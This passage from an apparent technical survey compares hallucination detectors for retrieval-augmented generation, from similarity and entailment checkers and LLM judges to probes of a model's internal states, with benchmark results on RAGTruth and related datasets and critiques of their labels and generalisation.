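4. Flag every new answer that scores at least this much.

With 600 known hallucinations and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 31st-lowest score, and 30 of the 600 fall below it. If new hallucinations resemble the known ones, the detector will catch about 95% of them. (A strict guarantee would require rounding down in step 3, but with 600 examples the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points.) The method doesn't limit how many sound answers are flagged, so a detector with a useless score can meet the target by flagging nearly everything.

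| Dataset | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's biographies | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| RAGTruth | Responses from six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT's responses | 94.5% | 100% |

On HaluEval, each of the three scores used alone also flagged at least 98% of sound answers. Lowering the target from catching 95% of hallucinations to catching 80% reduced the combined detector's false alarm rate only to 90%.

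A language model did much better than the similarity scores on the same data. Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini to read the document and the response and reply "faithful" or "hallucination". It flagged 7% of sound answers, but caught only 67% of hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the similarity scores would still flag about 78% of sound answers at that lower catch rate, so the difference in catch rates does not explain most of GPT-4o-mini's advantage.

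Sinha concludes that both similarity and entailment fail on real hallucinations, but the evidence against similarity is stronger. The entailment scores came from a general-purpose classifier, not one trained to check generated text, and combining two such classifiers reduced false alarms on HaluEval to 57%. The RAGTruth figure comes from only 65 sound answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. Sinha also treats HaluEval's errors as natural, whereas Niu and colleagues describe the dataset as a mixture of synthetic and natural responses. The results may therefore depend more on how subtle the errors are than on whether a model made them spontaneously. A swapped answer is usually about a different subject, which an embedding can detect.

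### What an entailment model has to do

A standard entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In RAG, the premise is the context and the hypothesis is a claim from the answer. The model processes both texts together, so it can connect a number in the claim to the words around that number in the context.

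For the ultrasound answer, that connection is the whole task. Let $B$ be the set of weeks that give the best pictures. According to the passage, $B = [24, 30]$. The answer promises the best pictures throughout $[20, 32]$, so the passage supports it only if

$$[20, 32] \subseteq [24, 30],$$

which is false. To get this right, the model has to attach "best pictures" to weeks 24 to 30, recognize that "good pictures" is a weaker promise, and compare the two ranges. It can go wrong by matching the answer to the passage's words "best performed between 20 and 32 weeks", where "best" describes the timing of the scan.

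*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes three widely used checkers of this kind. AlignScore compares an answer with chunks of the context, and its developers trained it on several tasks that involve judging whether two texts agree. MiniCheck's developers had too few human labels, so they used GPT-4 to write training examples of hallucinations. HHEM, from the search company Vectara, returns a single consistency score for a text and its source. Its open version was trained partly on RAGTruth's training data.

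Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, tested these models and others on RAGTruth's summaries. They gave each checker either one claim at a time or the whole summary. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Parameters | One claim at a time | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 67.9% | 52.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L | 355 million | 70.5% | 66.3% |
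| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | Undisclosed | 75.7% | 82.6% or 85.1%, depending on the prompt |

Splitting the summary helped the three small models and hurt the two larger ones. GPT-4o's prompts differed between the two columns, so part of its gap may come from the wording. A likely explanation for the overall pattern is that short claims are easier for a weak model to check, while a strong model gains more from seeing each claim with the text around it.

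A checker's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it checks. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a version of MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth responses before relying on it in a research assistant that runs on a group's own computers. Its AUROC was 0.950 on answers to questions, the task the assistant needed it for, but only 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks.

### Span detectors and judges in 2024

A span detector returns the unsupported words in an answer. LettuceDetect, for example, uses a small language model to label every token of the answer. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth to read the context and the response and write out the phrases that annotators had marked. They tested it on responses to 450 held-out inputs. On the same responses, they also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as prompted judges, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between samples.

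| Detector | Precision, responses | Recall, responses | F1, responses | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 49.7 | 71.9 | 58.8 | Not tested |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 52.7 |

GPT-4-turbo flagged almost every hallucinated response, but more than half of the responses it flagged contained no hallucinations. When it had to mark the hallucinated words, only 18.4% of the text it marked overlapped with what the annotators had marked. The fine-tuned model was far less capable in general but did much better, probably because it had learned what these annotators counted as a hallucination. It still missed about half of the text the annotators had marked. All the detectors tested on marking text found a smaller share of the subtle hallucinations than of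 the evident ones.

Even so, the fine-tuned detector was useful for choosing between answers. Niu and colleagues took pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B and picked the response with fewer flagged spans from each pair. This lowered the share of hallucinated responses from 52.4% to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flagged spans lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs without an answer.

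### Long contexts and scattered evidence

One wrong detail can have little effect on a checker's verdict when everything around it is right. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, gave an entailment model entire news articles and their summaries, and it caught 51.7% of the hallucinated summaries. They then had a language model split each summary into claims, cut the article into chunks of five different sizes, and scored each claim $c$ against every chunk $k$:

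$$\mathrm{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c).$$

Suppose one chunk of the ultrasound passage ends after "20 and 32 weeks" and gives the false claim an entailment probability of 0.60. If a longer chunk with both ranges gives a contradiction probability of 0.75, the claim scores 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. The detector flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. When all the scores are positive, the detector takes their geometric mean, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Three claims with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, which is below the detector's cutoff of 0.5.

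This raised recall to between 96% and 100%, depending on which model split the summaries, while precision fell from 83% to between 58% and 64%. On summaries of dialogue, about four out of five warnings were false. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they changed both the splitting and the chunks at once, so the gain in recall could come from either.

A larger test also found lower accuracy on long documents. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) evaluated their own commercial checker, which combines the verdicts of three models. One of those models alone had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on documents of 800 words or more. The long documents came from a different mix of datasets, so length may not explain the whole gap. Among multi-sentence summaries of news articles, the same model caught 21 of the 57 that were unsupported, while the full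 product caught 33. The product correctly judged 15 summaries that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time.

Cutting the context into chunks creates the opposite problem, because the evidence for a claim may be in several places. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a policy on free trials. One sentence limits an extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third sets its length at seven days. An answer saying that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days is correct, but a checker given two neighboring sentences at a time would reject it because no such pair supports the whole answer.

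RT4CHART therefore checks each claim twice:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims, without seeing the context.
2. A judge compares each claim with overlapping chunks of 25 sentences, and labels it supported, contradicted or absent.
3. The judge checks the claim again against the full context, using any supporting or contradicting chunk only as a hint about where to look.
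4. The software flags the answer if any claim is still contradicted or absent.

On 408 responses from RAGTruth, the check against the full context raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% and hardly changed precision. On a larger set of 2,675 responses, it also raised recall but lowered precision, and F1 stayed at 0.845.

### Claims that change when software splits them

Splitting can also drop a condition that a claim depends on, which causes the same errors here as in outside fact-checking. To prevent this, RT4CHART instructs the language model to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". But keeping the original words isn't always enough. Oukelmoun and colleagues have their model copy claims word for word, and report that pronouns are their main source of trouble. When a chunk contains "she" but not the name it refers to, the entailment model can find a contradiction where there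 is none.

Yu and colleagues also tried splitting the whole answer at once instead of sentence by sentence. On question answering, precision rose from 73.5% to 75.5%, but recall fell from 89.2% to 83.0%. Overall F1 hardly changed.

### When people disagree about support

Some failures come from cases that people also find hard. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had experts label 660 summaries by ten models. They called a hallucination "benign" if it was absent from the passage but supported by common knowledge or reasoning, "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it, and "unwanted" otherwise. When unwanted and questionable summaries were counted as hallucinated, the best of 12 detectors, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and the others scored between 44.9% and 56.3%.

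These scores don't show how detectors perform on ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors over a much larger collection and kept only passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When five detectors split three to two, at least two of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary can't exceed 60%. But the selection can't fully explain the low scores, because three versions of MiniCheck that weren't used in it also scored only 50.5% to 55.0%.

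The experts disagreed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly sound or clearly unwanted, and fell to 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category. Both figures are from after the annotators had discussed their differences, and before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

Tamber and colleagues found that a language model judges summaries better when it sees examples of human judgments. Their method, FaithJudge, shows the model nine other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels and explanations, before asking it to judge the tenth. On FaithBench's clearer cases, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for its best result without examples. It flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of 203 sound ones. The model may have learned from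 the examples which errors annotators consider unacceptable, or simply which parts of the article other models had summarized incorrectly. An operator can use FaithJudge to compare generators on a fixed set of articles, but not to check live answers, because nobody has labelled nine other answers to a new question.

FaithJudge was less reliable on benign hallucinations, and passed 50 of 84, much as GPT-4o accepted true additions in Qi and colleagues' tests.

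### How RAGTruth's labels changed

RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, but annotators who agree can still miss the same errors. In RAGTruth++, a later project, two independent reviewers re-examined 408 of the responses and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues tested several detectors against the new labels.

| Detector, tested on RAGTruth++ | Precision | Recall | F1 |
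|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART, using GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o mini, with a single prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | 0.727 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 100% | 26.9% | 0.424 |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 0.371 |

Yu and colleagues emphasize the 83% improvement over HHEM, the best of the published detectors in their main comparison. Most of that gain comes from the underlying language model, since GPT-4o mini scored 0.727 with a single prompt. RT4CHART's procedure helped much more with finding the unsupported words, raising F1 from 0.081 to 0.404. HHEM's low recall may partly reflect a change in labeling standards, because its open version was trained on the older labels.

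Yu and colleagues then relabelled RAGTruth's whole test set and reported 1.68 times as many hallucinations as before. A language model compared its judgments with the original labels and picked out 1,546 of the 2,675 responses for review, and two of the researchers decided those cases. They left the rest unchanged after a spot check of 70. This procedure could favor a detector that also relies on a language model, because any hallucination that both the original annotators and the language model missed would usually stay unmarked. RT4CHART's F1 of 0.845 on these labels, against 0.724 for HHEM, is therefore weaker evidence than its result on RAGTruth++.

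Contradictions remained hard to detect even with the new labels. RT4CHART identified only 40.9% of the answers that contradicted their context, although it may have flagged some of the others as merely unsupported. The ultrasound answer belongs to this group.

### The newest judges

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) compared five of them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. Three models had almost the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors.

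| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated responses missed | Sound responses flagged | Cost of all 2,675 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |

We can calculate an F1 of about 79 for Perplexity Decider, 77 for Jev and 76 for GPT-6 Sol from these error rates and the 943 hallucinated responses in the set. All three do much better than GPT-4-turbo, which scored 63.4 in 2024 on what appears to be nearly the same test set, but none clearly beats the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model that scored 78.7.

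The labels may explain this. Liu and colleagues used the original labels, and the fine-tuned Llama had learned to imitate the annotators who wrote them. As far as is publicly known, GPT-6 Sol had no such training. If the original annotators missed as many hallucinations as Yu and colleagues report, some of the roughly 500 responses that were labelled sound but flagged by GPT-6 Sol may contain real errors. Nobody has scored GPT-6 Sol against the new labels, so its actual false-alarm rate is uncertain.

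The wording of the question also matters. *Just Ask Jev* reports that Jev's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.788 with a general question about the response and 0.880 with a question specifically about faithfulness.

Hobbs and Hinson's test is broader, with 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Their product averaged 79.5% balanced accuracy, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, a frontier model given one plain instruction scored 79.6% and the product scored 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Scores varied widely by dataset. The product and the six leading models scored 87% to 90.5% on claims from RAGTruth, but they all scored about 60% on ExpertQA, which has specialists' questions and long answers.

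The RAGTruth figures are for single claims, and false alarms add up over a whole answer, as they do in external fact-checking. The product wrongly rejected 15.1% of RAGTruth's supported claims. If these errors were independent, an answer with five claims, all supported, would trigger at least one false alarm 56% of the time.

Combining checkers can help because they tend to fail on different claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found that a decision model and a frontier model tied on accuracy but made different errors. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two decision models confidently agreed that 5,911 claims were supported, and 98.7% of those claims were, compared with 78% of all claims. But this agreement covered only a fifth of the claims.

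### Failures of principle and failures of skill

Some of these methods cannot detect a subtle mismatch, however well built. Comparing sets of numbers gives the right and wrong versions of the ultrasound answer the same score, because it discards the information that distinguishes them. An embedding could in theory preserve that information, but the models in Sinha's tests evidently kept too little of it.

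Entailment models and LLM judges receive all the text they need to reject the ultrasound answer, and a careful person can do it from that text in under a minute. Their errors here come from limited ability, not missing information, and evidence from the past two years suggests that better models, better questions and closer reading of each claim reduce them. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt found more than twice as many hallucinated responses as HHEM did. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger model, GLM-4.7, inside RT4CHART raised recall on the same dataset from 71.8% to 98.3% and lowered precision only from 84.5% to 80.8%. On the larger relabelled set, however, the same change lowered precision from 78.1% to 66.3%, so the stronger model was also more prone to reject answers.

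Disputed inferences also limit how well a judge can agree with annotators. Suppose a passage describes a restaurant as "packed every night". Most people would accept an answer that calls it popular, but fewer would accept "you will need a reservation". When annotators disagree with each other, even a skilled judge can't give a verdict that matches them all. An operator can reduce the problem by writing rules for which inferences count as support, with examples, and giving them to both the annotators and the judge.

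## Reading the internal signals of a language model

A context checker sees only the text of the answer and its context. The case for looking inside the generator instead comes down to three steps:

1. Text alone can't show whether the generator used the context.
2. The generator's internal states can.
3. Internal states therefore reveal mismatches that checks on the text miss.

The output text alone can't show whether a model used the document it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. (Their "correctness" is close to what most RAG researchers call faithfulness.) Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. It may have taken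 the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and found a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and its output is identical to the first. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful by their definition.

But the third step doesn't follow from the other two. The document supports the Berlin answer however the model arrived at it, so there is no mismatch to reveal. A model can give an answer that the document supports without having used the document, and it can also use the document and still give an answer that the document doesn't support.

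| | The context supports the answer | The context does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the context | Berlin, taken from the document | Weeks 20 to 32 for the best ultrasound pictures, very probably copied from the passage |
| The model answered from memory | Berlin, recalled and then matched to a document | The London election is in 2016 |

A detector of unfaithful answers should flag the answers in the right-hand column. A perfect measure of context use would instead flag those in the lower row, so it would raise a false alarm about Berlin and miss the ultrasound answer. The argument therefore also needs the premise that mismatches occur mainly when a generator neglects its context. In a version of this premise, Yeh and colleagues conjecture that if the documents are relevant, correct and sufficient, an answer is more likely to be a hallucination when the model relies far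 more on internal knowledge than on the context.

### Support as a relation between two texts

The three-step argument also faces an objection of principle. Whether a context $C$ supports an answer $A$ depends on those two texts and not on who wrote the answer. If the label $y$ is a function of $C$ and $A$, then for any internal state $H$ of the generator,

$$P(y \mid C, A, H) = P(y \mid C, A).$$

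An ideal reader of the two texts would gain nothing from $H$, because the ultrasound sentence would be just as wrong if a person had written it. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) make the same point in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* and build a detector that does not access the generator.

Real context checkers are far from ideal, so internal signals could still help them. The generator may have already partly compared its answer with the retrieved context while writing. A detector that uses the generator's internal signals might therefore be more accurate, or need less computation, than a second model that has to make the comparison itself. Only testing such detectors against good context checkers can show whether this is true.

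A model's hidden states are determined by its weights and the text it processes, so anyone with the weights can recompute them by running the finished answer back through the model. Most detectors in this field work that way.

### Inside a layer

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state $x_t$ of every token $t$ in two steps:

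$$u_t^{l} = x_t^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_t^{l-1}), \qquad x_t^{l} = u_t^{l} + \text{FeedForward}^l(u_t^{l}).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, including those of the retrieved passage. It has many heads, each with its own attention weights. Some of these, called copying heads, mostly pass on the tokens they attend to. The feed-forward step transforms each token's hidden state separately, and earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of a model's parametric knowledge. Researchers call the running total $x_t$ the residual stream.

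The logit lens shows what a model would predict partway through its layers. It applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state, which gives a probability distribution $q(x_t^l)$ over the next token.

This design suggests that, roughly, attention supplies context and feed-forward layers supply memory, although feed-forward layers also process the information that attention brings in.

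Lookback Lens, as O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, describe it, uses attention alone. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, it takes the average attention paid to a context token, $m_C$, and the average paid to a token of the answer so far, $m_A$, and computes

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{m_C}{m_C + m_A}.$$

If the two averages are 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.75. A classifier learns which ratios, across all the heads, go with hallucinations. The ratios measure how much the model attends to the passage, but a model copying "20 and 32 weeks" from it into the wrong claim would also be attending to it closely.

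### ReDeEP

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *ReDeEP*, measure both sides of the division. To measure use of the context, they take the 10% of context tokens to which a head pays the most attention, average those tokens' final hidden states into a vector $e_t^{l,h}$, and compare it with the current token's final hidden state:

$$E_t^{l,h} = \cos(e_t^{l,h}, x_t^{L}).$$

To measure the contribution of memory, they use the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward step:

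$$P_t^{l} = \text{JSD}\big(q(u_t^{l}) \,\Vert\, q(x_t^{l})\big).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The hallucination score for a token combines the two measures over a selected set $F$ of feed-forward layers and a selected set $K$ of copying heads, with positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to data:

$$H_t = \alpha\sum_{l \in F} P_t^{l} - \beta\sum_{(l,h) \in K} E_t^{l,h}.$$

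Averaging over tokens gives the score for an answer. A second version compares chunks of text instead of single tokens.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on RAGTruth's sound responses than on its hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the model's predictions more in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the selected feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of sound responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. So these components matter for writing sound answers, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause the hallucinations that occur without interference.

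On RAGTruth, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.818 and 0.824 for Llama-2-13B. Perplexity scored 0.509 for the smaller model. But RAGAS, which has a language model check the answer against the context, scored 0.729, so the two versions had only a small advantage over comparing the texts.

Sun and colleagues use the ultrasound answer as their opening example and attribute it to Llama-2-70B. They explain the error as a conflict between a correct passage and the model's parametric knowledge, which they give as "between 24 and 32 weeks for the best pictures". This explanation fits poorly because the answer gives weeks 20 to 32, and the 20 is in the passage but not in the parametric version. Parametric knowledge may have contributed to linking "best pictures" with a range ending in 32, but the model evidently used the passage too. Its copying heads were probably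 attending to the same numbers in the passage while it wrote "20 and 32", which would raise the context score and make the error less likely to be flagged.

### LUMINA

ReDeEP's choice of heads and layers needs tuning for each model and dataset. LUMINA, the detector that Yeh and colleagues built, avoids this by measuring the whole model. It computes the next-token probabilities once with the retrieved documents in the prompt, giving $P_t$, and once with random documents in their place, giving $Q_t$. It then measures how far apart the two distributions are in meaning, using the embedding $\hat e_v$ of each candidate token $v$, scaled to length 1. With the version of the measure that Yeh and colleagues chose, their formula simplifies to

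$$\mathcal{E}_t = \frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_{v} \big(P_t(v) - Q_t(v)\big)\,\hat e_v \Big\rVert^2.$$

A large value means the prediction depends on which documents the model received. Because the measure is based on meaning, replacing one number with another probably raises the value less than replacing a word with an unrelated one, although many subtle mismatches consist of such a change in number.

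For internal knowledge, LUMINA measures how late in the stack the model settles on its answer. Let $v^*$ be the most probable next token in the final output, $p(v^*)$ its probability there, and $q_l(v^*)$ its probability at layer $l$ according to the logit lens. The score is

$$\mathcal{I}_t = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1 - \min\{q_l(v^*)/p(v^*),\,1\}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l / \mathcal{H}(q_l)},$$

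where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. If layer 20 gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the final output gives it 0.8, that layer adds $20 \times (1 - 0.25) = 15$ to the numerator. LUMINA reduces the score when the model wrote a less probable token than $v^*$, then subtracts half of $\mathcal{E}_t$ from half of $\mathcal{I}_t$ and averages over the answer.

Yeh and colleagues criticize earlier work for never checking whether such scores measure use. They tested four predictions, including that the context score would be higher with documents than without and that the internal-knowledge score would be lower. All four held for four models ($p < 0.001$), so the scores do seem to track use on average. But a late decision could also mean that the passage took more processing, and they report that many of the errors they couldn't otherwise explain came from tasks needing more reasoning.

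LUMINA clearly beat ReDeEP on RAGTruth for both Llama-2 models, with AUROCs of 0.765 against 0.727 and 0.857 against 0.806. It was slightly behind for Llama-3-8B, at 0.745 against 0.750. On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, LUMINA scored between 0.915 and 0.990. These scores are not decisive, because the published precision and recall imply that each test had about 79 answers, of which only 20, 12 and 10 were hallucinated. Length-normalized entropy, an output-level score, reached 0.910 there for Llama-2-7B, close to LUMINA's 0.915.

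Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 hallucinated RAGTruth responses that LUMINA had missed. In 64% of them, the summary was mostly accurate, which kept LUMINA's score low. Averaging the score over tokens hides a small error, just as averaging token probability does.

### TPA and CORTEX

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TPA* that a two-way split between context and memory leaves out much of the model. Their method divides each token's probability among seven sources: the question, the retrieved context, the earlier answer tokens, the current token, the feed-forward layers, the final normalization step and the initial embedding. It then adds up the contributions by part of speech, so a classifier can detect, for instance, nouns that depend unusually heavily on the normalization step. This traces a word's origin in more detail, but knowing the origin doesn't show that the context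 supports the claim.

*CORTEX* instead compares hidden states with and without the documents. An open model reads the finished answer twice, and the difference for token $i$ is

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with documents}} - h_i^{\text{without documents}}.$$

To trace the documents' influence through earlier parts of the answer, CORTEX adds up the earlier tokens' changes, weighted by the attention $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ pays to each of them, and subtracts the total:

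$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j.$$

A classifier trained on human-marked spans takes both vectors as input. Because $\Delta h_i$ has a direction as well as a size, the classifier can in principle learn more than how strongly the documents affected a token. It might learn that $\Delta h_i$ differs between tokens that conflict with the passage and tokens that agree with it, which would bring its output closer to measuring whether the passage supports a token.

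A final step smooths the scores, since annotators mark runs of words rather than isolated tokens. On answers to questions in RAGTruth, CORTEX found hallucinated tokens with an average precision of 0.547 to 0.594, depending on the open model, compared with 0.424 to 0.458 for the best earlier method. With Qwen3-8B, $\Delta h_i$ alone scored 0.473, adding $c_i$ raised this to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. The earlier methods had no smoothing in the main comparison, but CORTEX also outperformed them without smoothing. For judging whole answers, its lead over the best earlier method was small or absent.

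### An observer that did not write the answer

O'Neill and colleagues drop the generator altogether. In their set-up, an observer model reads the source followed by the text to be checked, and a linear probe uses the observer's hidden state $h$ at the final full stop:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$ define one direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far $h$ lies along it. The main tests used Google's Gemma-2-9B as the observer.

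For each news summary, GPT-4.1 models wrote a sentence that either followed the article or added an invented detail. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote endings for ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories. Some endings were consistent with the story, and others contradicted it, for example by having a bald character go for a haircut.

| Method | F1 on ContraTales |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.75 |
| Word overlap | 0.66 |
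| Check for new names | 0.55 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.48 |

The probe's F1 was 0.97 and 0.99 on the two news datasets but 0.75 when the errors were logical. If half of the endings contradict their stories, as the paired design suggests, a detector that flagged every story would score 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest gain. A 27-billion-parameter observer scored 0.84. Training the 9-billion-parameter observer on 1,000 correct endings raised its F1 to 0.89, although this may partly have taught it what o4-mini's correct endings look like.

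The probe transferred well between the two news datasets, whereas word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42 in one transfer. But GPT-4.1 models wrote the invented details in both datasets from the same instructions. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such text may contain patterns that real hallucinations lack.

The direction may partly separate repeated text from new text. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe over a million passages of unrelated text, repetitive passages consistently scored lowest. They then shifted a smaller model's hidden states along the direction as it wrote summaries. Shifting them one way produced hallucinations in 86% of summaries and almost no repetition, while shifting them the other way cut hallucinations to 35% but made 84% of summaries repetitive. If the direction does track repetition in part, the probe would catch invented details but struggle with subtle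 mismatches, which reuse the context's own words.

### Does the probe need the context?

You can't judge whether an answer is faithful from the answer alone, because the same answer may be faithful to one document and not to another. A detector that does well without the context must be using something else that correlates with the labels, such as style.

In 2026, Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested for this by running probes on three inputs: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, context and answer. On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe that tracked how hidden states change had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97 with the full input. Let $S$ be that area and $b$ the score from random guessing. The share of the signal that the answer supplies by itself is

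$$\frac{S_{\text{answer alone}} - b}{S_{\text{full input}} - b} = 0.806.$$

For example, if half of the answers were hallucinated, $b$ would be 0.5 and the probe would score about 0.88 without access to any documents.

Results were even worse on a stress test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the false answers. Using the answer alone worked nearly as well there as using the full input. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the short answers, which suggests that machine-written errors are a large part of the problem. Tests with shuffled labels and scrambled answers indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a simple leak in the software.

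On PHANTOM, a small gap remained between results with the full input and with the answer alone, so the audit doesn't show that these probes ignore the context. Magata and Shimomura describe the result as a mixture. But O'Neill and colleagues' news data were made in much the same way as the stress test, so an F1 of 0.99 on them is weak evidence that a probe detects whether the context supports the answer. The same doubt applies to any context checker trained on machine-written errors.

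### Recognizing the task instead of the error

RAGTruth's responses are natural, so they avoid that problem, but a rule that looks only at the type of task can score almost as well on them as the detector ReDeEP. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a deliberately naive rule that flags every business overview and passes everything else. For Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP.

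The rule works because business overviews contain far more hallucinations than the other tasks. AUROC compares pairs of answers, and in many pairs the hallucinated answer is an overview and the sound one isn't. A detector can rank those pairs correctly just by recognizing the task. This is easy because the business records are in JSON, a structured data format. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden states identified the JSON task perfectly.

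Scoring each task separately removes this advantage. The table gives AUROC on Llama-2-7B for the token version of ReDeEP and for a linear classifier trained on hidden states from the layer that worked best.

| RAGTruth task | Share of responses hallucinated | ReDeEP | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business overviews | 86% | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Answers to questions | 52% | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| News summaries | 46% | 0.577 | 0.638 |
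| All tasks together | | 0.732 | 0.795 |

ReDeEP did worse than chance on the business overviews and only moderately well on the other two tasks. The simpler classifier beat it on all three, but its scores also fell sharply when the tasks were separated.

LUMINA's results on RAGTruth should probably be discounted for the same reason. Yeh and colleagues confirmed a prediction that business overviews get higher internal-knowledge scores than summaries, so the score helps to tell the tasks apart. This objection doesn't apply to CORTEX, because its tests on RAGTruth used only answers to questions.

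Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another dataset of questions about passages. All five methods, including ReDeEP, scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall. ReDeEP has settings instead of a trained classifier, but these didn't transfer either. On Dolly, a dataset with accurate contexts, it scored 0.622 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing new detectors with naive rules and linear probes, tuning the detectors on one dataset and testing them on another, and checking whether they can find the incorrect words.

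### Knowledge recall and chains of thought

Even a real internal signal may represent something other than what a user cares about. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may use that association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" incorrectly.

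One study tested whether detectors that read a model's internal signals can separate wrong answers from correct ones, using 12,293 factual prompts without documents. It sorted the wrong answers by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the prediction changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on learned associations with the subject, so the error was classed as associated. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69.

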